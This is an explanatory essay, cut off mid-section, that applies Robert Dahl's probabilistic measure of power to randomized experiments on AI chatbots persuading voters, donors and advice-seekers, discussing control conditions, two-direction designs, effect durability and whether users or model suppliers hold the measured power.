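# Randomized experiments as measurements of AI power over human decisions

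## Dahl's measure of power and what randomization adds

One party has power over another, in the sense used here, when it can change what the other does. Several social scientists tried to quantify this kind of power during the 1950s. The best-known attempt came from Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. He defined the amount of power as the probability that a person does something when someone else acts on them, minus the probability that the person would do it without that action.

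Randomized experiments on AI systems yield a number of the same form as Dahl's measure. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk with a chatbot about, say, a ballot measure, then compare their support for it with that of participants who had no such conversation. The same design can test the effect of a model's advice to a doctor or the order of posts in a feed. Researchers can reasonably treat the difference between the groups as a measurement of power, but how good a measurement it is depends on what Dahl's definition requires and how much of that an experiment can provide.

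### From a street corner to a formula

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He illustrated this with two traffic scenes. In the first, he stands on a street corner and tells himself that he commands every driver to keep to the right side of the road. They all do, but they would have done so without him, and most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed power over the traffic. In the second, a policeman at an intersection where cars ordinarily go straight orders drivers to turn, and they turn. Behavior matches the command in both scenes, so a match is not enough to establish power. The policeman has power because the drivers would otherwise have gone straight.

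Dahl thought the claim that A has power over B was nearly useless unless it also specified the power's base, means, scope and amount. The base is the resources the actor can draw on, which for a US president facing Congress include patronage, the veto and personal charm. The means are what the actor does with those resources, such as promising a judgeship or threatening a veto. The scope is the range of responses the actor can get from the other party, whom Dahl calls the respondent, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is stated as a probability, and it makes sense only for a stated means and scope.

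For the amount Dahl gave a formula. Let w be something A does and x a response by the respondent. Then

M = P(x | A does w) − P(x | A does not do w)

where P(x | A does w) stands for the probability of x given that A does w. The letter M comes from *Macht*, the German word for power. Suppose the Senate will raise taxes with probability 0.4 if the president makes a televised appeal and with probability 0.1 if he makes none. The president's M for that vote, by means of that appeal, is 0.3.

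In Dahl's fuller illustration, a student named Jones has about one chance in a hundred of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. Dahl politely asks him to read it, and the chance is still one in a hundred, so M is 0. Dahl then threatens to fail Jones in his course if he doesn't, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. Now M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Only the means and the base behind it differ between the two cases, so M depends on the means used. If a chatbot's mild suggestion changes nothing in a trial, a two-hour argument might still have an effect.

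M runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the respondent always does x after A's act and never does it otherwise, 0 when A's act doesn't change the probability of x, and negative when A's act makes x less likely. Dahl imagines a father who asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn, a request that always sends the boy swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, pointed out that even this is an ability to influence, because a father who knows how his son reacts can order the opposite of what he wants. Comparing M between actors is harder. Dahl thought it required first judging that their respondents and responses are comparable, and he knew of no satisfying way to combine scope, number of respondents and change in probability into one scale.

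He also set two conditions that do not appear in the formula. The first is a time lag, meaning that A's act has to come before the response. In Dahl's example, a corporation's president announces policies and the top officials immediately comply. He appears to be in charge, but an investigation finds that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of those policies to him first. The second condition is some connection between actor and respondent, or at least an opportunity for one. Dahl left "connection" undefined and valued the condition mainly because it lets a researcher rule out many supposed power relations early.

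M does not depend on what A intends. The researcher has to decide which response counts as positive, and will often choose the one A wants, but the subtraction works equally well with any other choice. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin doubts that Dahl's verbal definition is as neutral about intent, because "getting" someone to do something ordinarily implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. Baldwin adds that in 1976 Dahl revised the definition so that A's preferences lead to the change in B's behavior, which made it easier to handle people who act on what they expect A to want. The objection seems right about the English verb, but the formula doesn't use that verb, so researchers can measure how much a chatbot changed people's votes without first settling whether a chatbot intends anything.

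### The chameleon in the voting record

The obvious way to estimate M is to look up what happened when A acted and when A did not. Dahl tried something close to this on the US Senate with the political scientist James March and another colleague, Nasatir. They wanted to rank 34 senators by their influence over the Senate's decisions on foreign policy and on tax and economic policy between 1946 and 1954. Nobody had recorded whether each senator worked for a bill before the vote, worked against it or did nothing, so they used his recorded vote as a sign of what he had done.

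A roll call shows only yes and no, so the cases in which a senator did nothing disappear from view. Dahl showed that this need not matter to the arithmetic. Take the senator's power when he works for a bill (the pass rate then, minus the pass rate when he does nothing) and add his power when he works against one (the pass rate when he does nothing, minus the pass rate when he opposes). The "does nothing" term cancels, which leaves

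M* = P(bill passes | senator is for it) − P(bill passes | senator is against it)

The actual ranking used a variant that compared the senators in pairs. Both versions have a defect that Dahl called the problem of the chameleon.

The chameleon is a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Suppose 60 of 100 bills pass, he always guesses right, and his vote never decides the outcome. All 60 of the bills he votes for pass, and none of the 40 he votes against do. His M* is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value, although he has influenced nobody. Dahl remarks that, by common sense, it is the Senate that has the power.

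If a coin decides how the chameleon votes, he will support about 50 of the bills and oppose about 50, and about 30 of each group will pass. The pass rate is 0.6 either way, so the difference is 0, which is correct because he has no influence. Real influence still shows up under randomization. Dahl supposes elsewhere that there is a 0.6 chance that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will back federal aid to education, and that Lyndon Johnson, as majority leader, could raise it to 0.8 by giving the measure his full support. If a coin decided which measures of this kind Johnson supported, the success rates would still be about 0.8 with his support and 0.6 without it, so his M would be about 0.2.

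Dahl instead proposed counting chameleon behavior as doing nothing and estimating M* only from the bills on which a senator really worked. This solves the conceptual problem but requires observing senators before the vote, and Dahl thought such observations would rarely exist for past sessions. He also described a similar case, the satellite, who follows one powerful colleague and so ranks as high as that colleague. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, had similarly warned that the premiers of Hungary and Romania may appear to behave alike, but that this is not sufficient evidence that either influences the other. In 1955, Moscow's influence over both would have been an obvious alternative explanation.

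A recommender system that predicts tastes well is much like the chameleon. If it mostly recommends films people were about to choose anyway, its logged recommendations will closely match their choices, but we can learn very little from that match about the system's influence.

### Random assignment and the average effect

Statisticians describe the difficulty using potential outcomes. Each participant in a study has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the AI acts on them and Y(0) if it does not. Each outcome is 1 if the person gives the response being studied and 0 otherwise. The AI's effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because the AI either acts on a person or does not, so only one of the two outcomes occurs.

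Averages are easier to estimate. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study, which equals the mean of Y(1) minus the mean of Y(0). Researchers can estimate those two means from two separate groups of people, without knowing both outcomes for anyone.

Suppose that 800 of 2,000 participants would sign a petition after a conversation with a chatbot and that 600 would sign without one. The average treatment effect is (800 − 600) / 2,000 = 0.10, but the researchers don't know either figure. They randomly assign 1,000 people to talk to the chatbot and the other 1,000 to the control condition, which is whatever the comparison group receives in place of the AI's action (here, no conversation). Each group is a random sample of the 2,000, so on average the chatbot group includes 400 of the 800 who would sign after a conversation, and the control group includes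 300 of the 600 who would sign without one. Those are the people who sign. Averaged over many random draws, the difference in shares, 40% minus 30%, therefore equals the average treatment effect.

Dahl's M fits the same scheme if responses are treated as probabilities, as Dahl treated them. Each participant then has two probabilities of signing, one with the conversation and one without, and that person's M is the first minus the second. Random assignment makes the expected share of signers in the chatbot group equal to the average of the first probability over all 2,000 people, and the expected share in the control group equal to the average of the second. The chatbot group's share minus the control group's share therefore estimates the average M. This would not hold if assignment depended on how people were likely to respond, as the chameleon's votes do. The groups could then differ in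 how likely they already were to sign, and the difference in shares would combine that with the chatbot's influence.

The idea that chance can make groups comparable is older than this work on power. Campbell and Stanley, in their survey of experimental designs for educational research, credit it to McCall, who wrote in 1923 of "groups equated by chance" and noted that the number of subjects must be large enough. They also say that educational researchers found the idea hard to accept and kept trying to match groups by hand, a method they call appealing and misleading. Random assignment balances, on average, even the traits that nobody thought to record, which matching cannot do.

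McCall's proviso about numbers matters because any single draw can be lucky or unlucky. By chance, a few too many willing signers may land in the chatbot group. A confidence interval expresses how far luck of this kind could have shifted the result. For shares of 40% and 30% in groups of 1,000 each, the usual 95% interval extends on either side of the difference by

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04

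so the estimate is 0.10 plus or minus about 0.04, or roughly 0.06 to 0.14. If researchers ran the study many times and computed the interval afresh each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average effect. With only 100 people per group the same shares would give 0.10 plus or minus 0.13. That interval includes zero, and the study could not rule out that the chatbot had no power at all over the signing of petitions. A narrow interval is no protection against a bad design, since the calculation allows for chance and for nothing else.

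Writing Y(1) and Y(0) as two fixed outcomes assumes that what a person does depends only on that person's own treatment. Statisticians call this the assumption of no interference. It fails when one participant's treatment changes another participant's outcome, or when a person's earlier treatment changes their later decisions. Suppose that people in the chatbot group repeat its arguments to friends in the control group, and that signing among the friends rises from 30% to 35%. The difference between the groups shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, even though the chatbot has caused more signatures than it would have if its arguments hadn't spread. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the arguments spread after people are assigned to groups.

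A trial meets Dahl's first condition by design, because the AI acts before the researchers record the response. The researchers have to check the second condition, that the AI and the participant are connected. Participants who were assigned to the chatbot but never opened the chat window had no connection with it, and counting them as treated pulls the estimate toward zero.

### An AI system in the place of A

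Dahl might have been uneasy about describing power in terms of effects. He saw that his definition raised the question of whether power is simply a kind of cause, but he deliberately avoided it because he knew of no generally accepted answer to the problems it would raise. Later writers nevertheless connected his work to causation. Baldwin, in an earlier article on international relations, lists Dahl among those who developed the idea of power as a type of causation. Riker associated Dahl's measure with what he called recipe causality, in which A causes B if people can make B happen by making A happen, as when they heat iron to make it glow.

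Riker meant this partly as a criticism, because a recipe takes everything except the manipulated ingredient as given. A monopolist who restricts supply raises the price only if demand stays where it is, so explaining the price requires knowing about demand as well. Riker would have preferred a definition of power that rested on a full account of why the outcome occurred. Randomized trials are a very pure form of recipe causality, so his criticism applies to them too. The 0.10 in the petition example is what the conversation added given that petition, those participants and that week's news, and it doesn't explain why 30% would have signed anyway. This limitation seems acceptable for the narrower purpose of measuring what A can bring about.

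Dahl also restricted the relation to human beings, whether individuals, groups, offices or governments, largely for the practical reason that they were a big enough subject. M can be calculated the same way when A is an AI system, because it requires only an act that can be present or absent and a response that may or may not follow. Dahl's other terms are harder to apply. A chatbot's base might include its fluency, what it has stored about the user and its position inside an app that millions of people open every day. Much of that belongs to the company that runs it, whereas a president's patronage and charm are his own. The company can also change the means overnight by rewriting the system's instructions. A researcher has to specify whether w is the system's act or the company's, because that determines whose power M describes.

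In persuasion trials where the researchers instruct the AI to persuade, M measures what the act accomplishes when the system performs it, but not how often the system would do so unprompted in ordinary use. Such a trial measures a capacity, which fits Riker's phrase "power is potential cause."

AI systems are far better subjects than senators or states in one respect, because it is easier to estimate what people would have done without their influence. *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online text on international relations, says it is almost impossible to observe what one country would have done had another not intervened. With a chatbot, researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to have the same kind of conversation and thousands of others to have none.

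This literature included small experiments from early on. March's 1955 survey describes a method in which two people answer two-choice questions and then have to agree on a joint answer wherever they differ. If all the decisions count equally, the share of disagreements that one person wins is an index of that person's influence. In 1956 March published a paper in *Sociometry* on measuring influence in experimental and semi-experimental groups, and Dahl listed it among his references the following year.

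Dahl did not expect good data to be common. He ended his article with a dialogue between a "conceptual" theoretician, who defends M, and a strict "operationalist", who cares only about what researchers can observe. The operationalist argues that the necessary observations will almost never exist for a body like the Senate. Researchers will have to use whatever data they can find, he says, so each study will in effect measure something different, and it would be more honest to speak of Power 1, Power 2 and so on, or to drop the word "power". The theoretician concedes nearly all of this but rejects the conclusion. He replies that a formal definition gives researchers a standard against which to compare the measures they really use. They may have to work with defective measures, but they will know how those measures are defective, and this may help them invent methods that come closer to the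 concept.

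## Measuring persuasion: choosing what the AI is compared with

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has a design typical of AI persuasion trials. A participant first answers three questions about a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is their attitude rating. Software then randomly assigns them a conversation partner, without telling them whether it is a person or a machine. In the treatment groups, the partner argues for the proposal. In the control group, a chatbot discusses a neutral, non-political topic. They exchange typed messages for up to ten rounds, and the median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The participant then answers the three questions again, and the researchers compare the treatment group's average second rating with the control group's.

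Without a control group, subtracting each person's first rating from their second can give a misleading measure of persuasion. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one or the other leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and asked people how likely they were to vote. Canadian supporters of Mark Carney who first put their likelihood of voting at 100% were 1.2 points lower after talking with a chatbot that favored him. The drop probably came from random variation in their answers rather than from the chatbot, because a person who starts at 100 can only stay there or fall, so any variation lowers the average. Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland by this effect, which is called regression to the mean. Answers in a comparison group vary in the same way,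 so comparing the groups removes the problem.

The first rating still makes the estimate more precise. In the US experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's first ratings accounted for about 94% of the variation in their second ratings. This makes the margin of error about a quarter as wide as it would be with the second ratings alone, since √(1 − 0.94) ≈ 0.25.

### What each comparison measures

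A trial measures the difference between a treatment and a control condition, so its result depends on which control researchers choose. As Tappin explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, the same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless against the existing treatment. In Dahl's formula, the control condition supplies the second term, P(x | A does not do w). The meaning of "not doing w" is fairly clear when a policeman directs traffic, but it's less clear for a chatbot, because someone who doesn't talk to it about immigration may instead see an advertisement about immigration, argue about it with a relative, or not think about it at all.

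The EU's AI Act has the same gap. It prohibits harmful manipulative systems that cause people to take a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", which is very close to this report's definition of power. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what "otherwise" refers to.

Researchers use a no-contact control to measure the effect of an AI on people who would otherwise have had no contact. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, a fifth of the participants saw no message, while most of the others read one written by an AI. The difference between these two groups includes the effect of the arguments and of everything else that comes with the encounter, such as the minutes spent thinking about the issue. This comparison suits a campaign that would otherwise not have reached these people.

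Using a neutral chat as the control removes more from the estimate. The control participants also type to a machine for several minutes, so if that puts people in an agreeable mood, it does so in both groups, and subtracting one group's result from the other's leaves the effect of the persuasive content. For attitudes to a policy, the two controls may well give similar estimates, since there is no obvious reason for a pleasant chat about something else to change anyone's view of the policy. The estimates could differ a lot for an outcome like loneliness, which a chat about anything might relieve.

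Comparing a conversation with a static message measures how much the conversation adds to the text. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments on 76,977 British adults with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some participants only read a 200-word argument. Arguments written by GPT-4o moved them 6.1 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, and conversations with the same model moved people 2.9 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation another 3.6. The short text therefore had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect. A comparison only with people who had no persuasive conversation would not have shown this.

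By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring the message to the reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results may be compatible, because a three-point advantage is hard to detect without a very large sample.

Comparing the AI with a human persuader shows whether a campaign would do better with the AI than with what it already uses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) included a placebo and a human persuader in the same experiment. American participants watched an unrelated video as the placebo, watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, or discussed that policy with a chatbot. Compared with the placebo, the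 chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points and the human video by 13.5. The chatbot's advantage over the human video was 6.8 percentage points, a third of its advantage over the placebo. Even that comparison slightly favors the chatbot, which wrote a median of 614 words, while the video lasted no more than a minute. It also excludes the cost of getting voters to sit through a chat, which matters a great deal for the total effect.

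### AI against expert persuaders

A chatbot could persuade people more than a short video does simply because it had more time. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore compared AI systems with people in live conversations of the same format, and tried hard to find people who could out-persuade the AI. Their four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. They used leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and in the three experiments on attitudes they instructed the models to persuade by providing information. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the first two experiments.

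The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to world champion debaters. The researchers ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 laypeople and kept about the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four who had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for a second experiment after eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. For a third experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

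| Human persuaders | Shift against a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All of these leads except the 4.1-point one come from a pooled analysis of all three attitude experiments, in which AI's own effect is about 13 points rather than 13.9. Coaching increased the debaters' effect by about 1 point, which could be chance (95% interval: −0.5 to 2.5). No individual layperson or debater had an estimated effect above the AI average.

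AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write shorter messages and reply more slowly. Without these limits, the AI wrote about 294 words per message and sent them in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With them, the AI wrote about 55 words per message and waited about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead was then 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as evidence that the AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information faster.

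The AI's advantage is 13.9, 4.1 or 0 points, depending on the comparison. The 0 measures whether the AI argues more skillfully than a top debater when both have the same time and space. A campaign choosing between debaters and a chatbot would care about the 4.1, since it would have no reason to slow the chatbot down. A campaign that couldn't afford debaters would care about the 13.9. After coaching, debaters achieved about 70% of what the AI did, so these results don't suggest that they are weak.

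The fourth experiment, like the petition-signing experiments discussed below, measured an action instead of an attitude. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation to the charity achieves. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per participant and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

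In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same proposals again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. In the earlier *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after one month.

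Researchers measuring power therefore need to report when they measured the effect, as well as the control condition. A campaign that reaches voters the day before an election may get close to the immediate effect, while one that reaches them the previous winter may get very little of it unless it talks to them again.

### Arguing for either side

Lin and colleagues designed their election experiments differently. They didn't compare a persuasive chatbot with silence or a neutral chat. They randomly assigned some people to a chatbot that argued for one candidate and the rest to a chatbot that argued for the opponent. If x is a vote for the first candidate, the result is

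P(x | AI argues for x) − P(x | AI argues against x)

This measure has the same form as M*, which Dahl used for senators because their voting records didn't show when they had done nothing. M* wrongly credited influence to a "chameleon", a senator who guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way. An AI can't gain credit by guessing here, because chance decides which side it takes.

Adding and subtracting what people would do if the AI were silent splits the difference into two brackets:

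[P(x | for) − P(x | silent)] + [P(x | silent) − P(x | against)]

The left bracket is what the AI adds by arguing for the candidate, and the right bracket is what it takes away by arguing against. The two-direction measure is therefore usually larger than a comparison with silence. If the AI is equally effective on both sides, the measure is exactly twice as large, so half of it is comparable with the 13.9 points above.

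In the US experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Those who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The US gap may have been smaller because Americans had firmer opinions. The statistical model based on first ratings accounted for about 94% of the variation in second ratings in the US but just under 80% in the other two countries, which fits that explanation without proving it. In Canada, the gap was 5.9 points smaller when the researchers told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

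Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election took place that day, which gives differences in probability directly. In the US, people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one, and 2.2 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump when the chatbot favored him. In Canada, the differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre. In the first round of Poland's election, they were 9.5 points for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. People may not have voted the way they said they would.

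In the two-direction design, both groups have the same sort of conversation about the same election, so anything that affects them equally cancels out when they are compared. The design also needs fewer participants because it measures a larger effect. The number required falls with the square of the effect, so researchers can detect an effect twice as large with a quarter as many people.

The two-direction measure compares people's choices when a chatbot favors one candidate with their choices when it favors the other. If a company can choose which candidate its popular chatbot favors, changing sides would withdraw its help from one candidate and give it to the other. The two-direction measure includes both changes, while a comparison with no persuasion misses the first. For a campaign that can only add its own chatbot where there would otherwise be no persuasion, the gain over that baseline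 is the right measure.

The design can't show how much of the total comes from arguing for a candidate and how much from arguing against one. An AI that was very good at putting people off a candidate and useless at recommending one could get the same score as an AI that was moderately good at both. In another experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, Lin and colleagues used both designs. Among people without extreme views, support was 22.7 points higher after the AI argued for a yes vote than after it argued for a no vote. For people with strong views, they used a control group instead. The AI raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points but lowered it among strong supporters by only 5.6. These groups were small (99 opponents and 209 supporters) and contained different kinds of people, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects for any one person.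 Still, the difference suggests that halving a two-direction result to estimate each effect can be badly wrong.

### From points to probabilities

Unlike Dahl's M, a shift of 13.9 points on a rating scale is not a difference between two probabilities, so it does not mean that the AI converts 13.9% of the people it talks to.

Suppose 100 people all rate a proposal at 40, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. If the AI moves each of them to 48, the mean rises by 8 points but nobody becomes a supporter, so M for supporting the proposal is 0. If it instead moves 20 of them to 80 and leaves the rest at 40, the mean also rises by 8 points, but there are 20 new supporters and M is 0.20. If everyone had started at 45, raising each rating by 8 points would have taken them all to 53, and M would be 1.

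There is an exact relation between the two, however. For ratings in whole numbers from 0 to 100,

mean rating = P(rating ≥ 1) + P(rating ≥ 2) + … + P(rating ≥ 100)

because a person who gives a rating of 40 counts toward the first 40 terms and none of the others. Each term is the probability of a yes-or-no response, such as "rates the proposal at least 60". Subtracting the control group's equation from the treatment group's leaves a hundred differences, each of which has the form of M. A shift of 13.9 points therefore means that these hundred values of M average 0.139. The trouble is that nobody cares about most of them. In a referendum only one threshold matters, the one at which a person switches from voting no to voting yes, and M at that threshold could be well above or below the average.

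Researchers can get closer to M by counting people who switch from opposing a proposal to supporting it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various classes of human persuader. The estimated difference is 16.5 percentage points, with an interval from 12.9 to 20.1. Like M, this is a difference in the probability of a definite response, but it compares the AI with human persuaders. The 48% alone isn't M either, because some people who mildly oppose a proposal will say they support it if asked again 15 minutes later. If 10% did so after a neutral chat (a figure invented for illustration), the AI's M against a neutral chat would be 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38, and it would apply only to people who started out opposed.

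Chen and colleagues made a similar conversion for everyone in their study, recording answers on a five-point scale as 1 for any degree of support and 0 for indifference or opposition. Their estimates, 0.203 for the chatbot and 0.135 for the human video, are therefore average values of M for supporting the policy, with the unrelated video standing in for "A does not do w". This conversion ignores changes of opinion that don't move a person into or out of support, so someone who goes from strong opposition to indifference counts as unchanged.

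In the donation experiment, AI's 14.7-pence advantage over the canvassers combines how many people gave with how much they gave. The probability of giving anything to Save the Children was only 6.0 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and among those who gave, the average gift was 12.9 pence higher. Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts. "Three times as effective" therefore doesn't mean three times as many donors, though the extra money still benefits the charity.

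### Whose power the number describes

In these experiments, the researchers picked the position and told the model to argue for it. The chatbots in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues carried out the assigned persuasion task every time. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments by Vargiu and Nai, includes a figure headed "AI models as political actors". Calling the model the actor is odd if it would have argued just as readily for the opposite position.

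M compares what happens if someone does w with what happens if they don't, so it seems reasonable to assign the power to whoever makes that choice. In a trial, researchers choose whether a participant gets a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. In an election, a campaign would make the equivalent choice, so the 13.9 points are what the campaign would gain by using the chatbot. On this reading, most persuasion trials measure the power of a user who has an obedient model.

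Some of the same experiments also give an idea of how much the model supplier's choices matter. The *Levers* study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested two versions of GPT-4o that were similar in scale but that OpenAI had trained differently after the initial stage, and found that they differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. The best of eight instructions, which told the model to provide information, beat a plain request to be persuasive by only 2.3 points. In that comparison, OpenAI's training decisions affected people's attitudes more than a user's choice of instructions did. The same instruction can also work differently on different models. Chen and colleagues found that a prompt to use information made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 0.171 to 0.127.

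A supplier's largest decision is whether its model will argue for a position at all. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will defend, which would concentrate influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models. This makes the supplier's power hard to separate from the user's. Suppose a conversation shifts attitudes by 13.9 points, but can happen only if the campaign deploys the chatbot and the supplier permits it. Given the supplier's permission, the campaign's decision makes a difference of 13.9 points, and given the campaign's decision, so does the supplier's permission. Both figures are correct, but adding them would give 27.8 points, twice the actual shift.

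A supplier has less power when its users can switch to another model. On the immigration question, Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (0.224) of the four models that Chen and colleagues first tested, and Grok 4 had the smallest (0.188). A campaign that lost access to Claude and had to use Grok would therefore lose about 0.036, not the full 0.224. Free models that people can run themselves limit suppliers' power further. In the *Levers* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used extra training to raise the effect of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If every major supplier refused to argue for a particular position and the open models were much less persuasive, the suppliers together would have far more power than any one of them alone.

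To measure the model's own power, researchers would have to leave more of the choice to the model. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* partly did this. It told ChatGPT to persuade people of the view that academic economists agree on, but left ChatGPT to determine what that view was. If ChatGPT had picked the wrong view, people might have moved in a direction that no researcher chose. Even then, one could attribute the choice to the company that trained the model. There is probably no single right way to attribute it, but anyone who reports such a trial as a measurement of power should specify who could have decided differently.

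### Saying what the researchers want to hear

Study participants often work out what a study is about, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Even without being told, anyone who has just read 14 minutes of arguments for a proposal can guess which answer would count as a success. Part of the 13.9 points could therefore come from people giving polite answers without changing their minds.

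How much politeness distorts the result depends on the control condition. Suppose politeness adds 2 points in whichever direction the chatbot argues. A neutral chat gives no hint about the desired answer, so a comparison with it overstates the AI's effect by 2 points. The two-direction design overstates it by 4, because politeness pushes the two groups apart. In a comparison with human persuaders, both groups get the same hint and the politeness cancels. AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters is therefore less exposed to the objection than the 13.9 points are. The slowed-down AI argued for the same proposals as the full-speed AI but moved people 4.2 points less. It's hard to see why politeness would depend so much on word count, although a longer argument may give a stronger hint. Donations cost participants real money, but never more than £1, and giving to charity in front of researchers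 may also be a way of pleasing them.

Hackenburg and colleagues rely mainly on their follow-up. They argue that effects lasting months are hard to reconcile with people merely saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This seems right about the 1.9 points that remained. But the follow-up can't show whether the 11 points that disappeared came from arguments people forgot or from politeness that ended with the session. The human persuaders' results don't settle this either. If their 7.3-point effect had lasted as well as the AI's, about a seventh of it, or roughly 1 point, would have remained, which is within the interval the researchers found (−1.1 to 1.9). The follow-up was also not preregistered, unlike the original experiments.

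The one-month follow-up in the *Levers* study gives a tighter limit on how much of the effect was politeness. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If politeness doesn't last that long, it accounted for at most about 60% of the immediate effect, and probably less, because people also forget things in a month. If the same proportions applied to the 13.9 points, at least 5 points would be real change in attitude, but this is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different models.

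## Measuring advice: separating influence from agreement

In most persuasion trials, researchers choose what the AI will argue for without regard to what each participant already thinks. When a person asks for advice, however, the AI recommends something that suits the problem they describe and often suits them as well. Many people would have done it anyway, so their following the recommendation is weak evidence that the AI influenced them.

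Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a cough that has lasted a month. It tells them all to see a doctor, and 80 of them go. If 70 would have gone without asking, the chatbot's M for seeing a doctor is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Dahl's measure captures how far the advice changes what people do, which can be very little even when most of them follow it. It doesn't measure whether the change is good or bad for them. The ten extra visits may have caught two cases of pneumonia, or they may all have been unnecessary.

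### Randomizing access and randomizing content

The most direct way to learn what people would do without advice is to withhold it from some of them at random. When the advice differs from person to person, researchers also need to know what the AI would have recommended to those who received no advice. They can find out by running the AI on every case and hiding its recommendations from the control group, which *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes as deploying the tool silently. Researchers can then measure how often people make the recommended choice without seeing the recommendation.

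Silent deployment suits a chatbot less well than an algorithm that reads a file, because the chatbot's advice depends on a conversation that the control group never has. Researchers could ask everyone to write down their problem beforehand and generate hidden advice from that, but this advice might differ from what a conversation would have produced.

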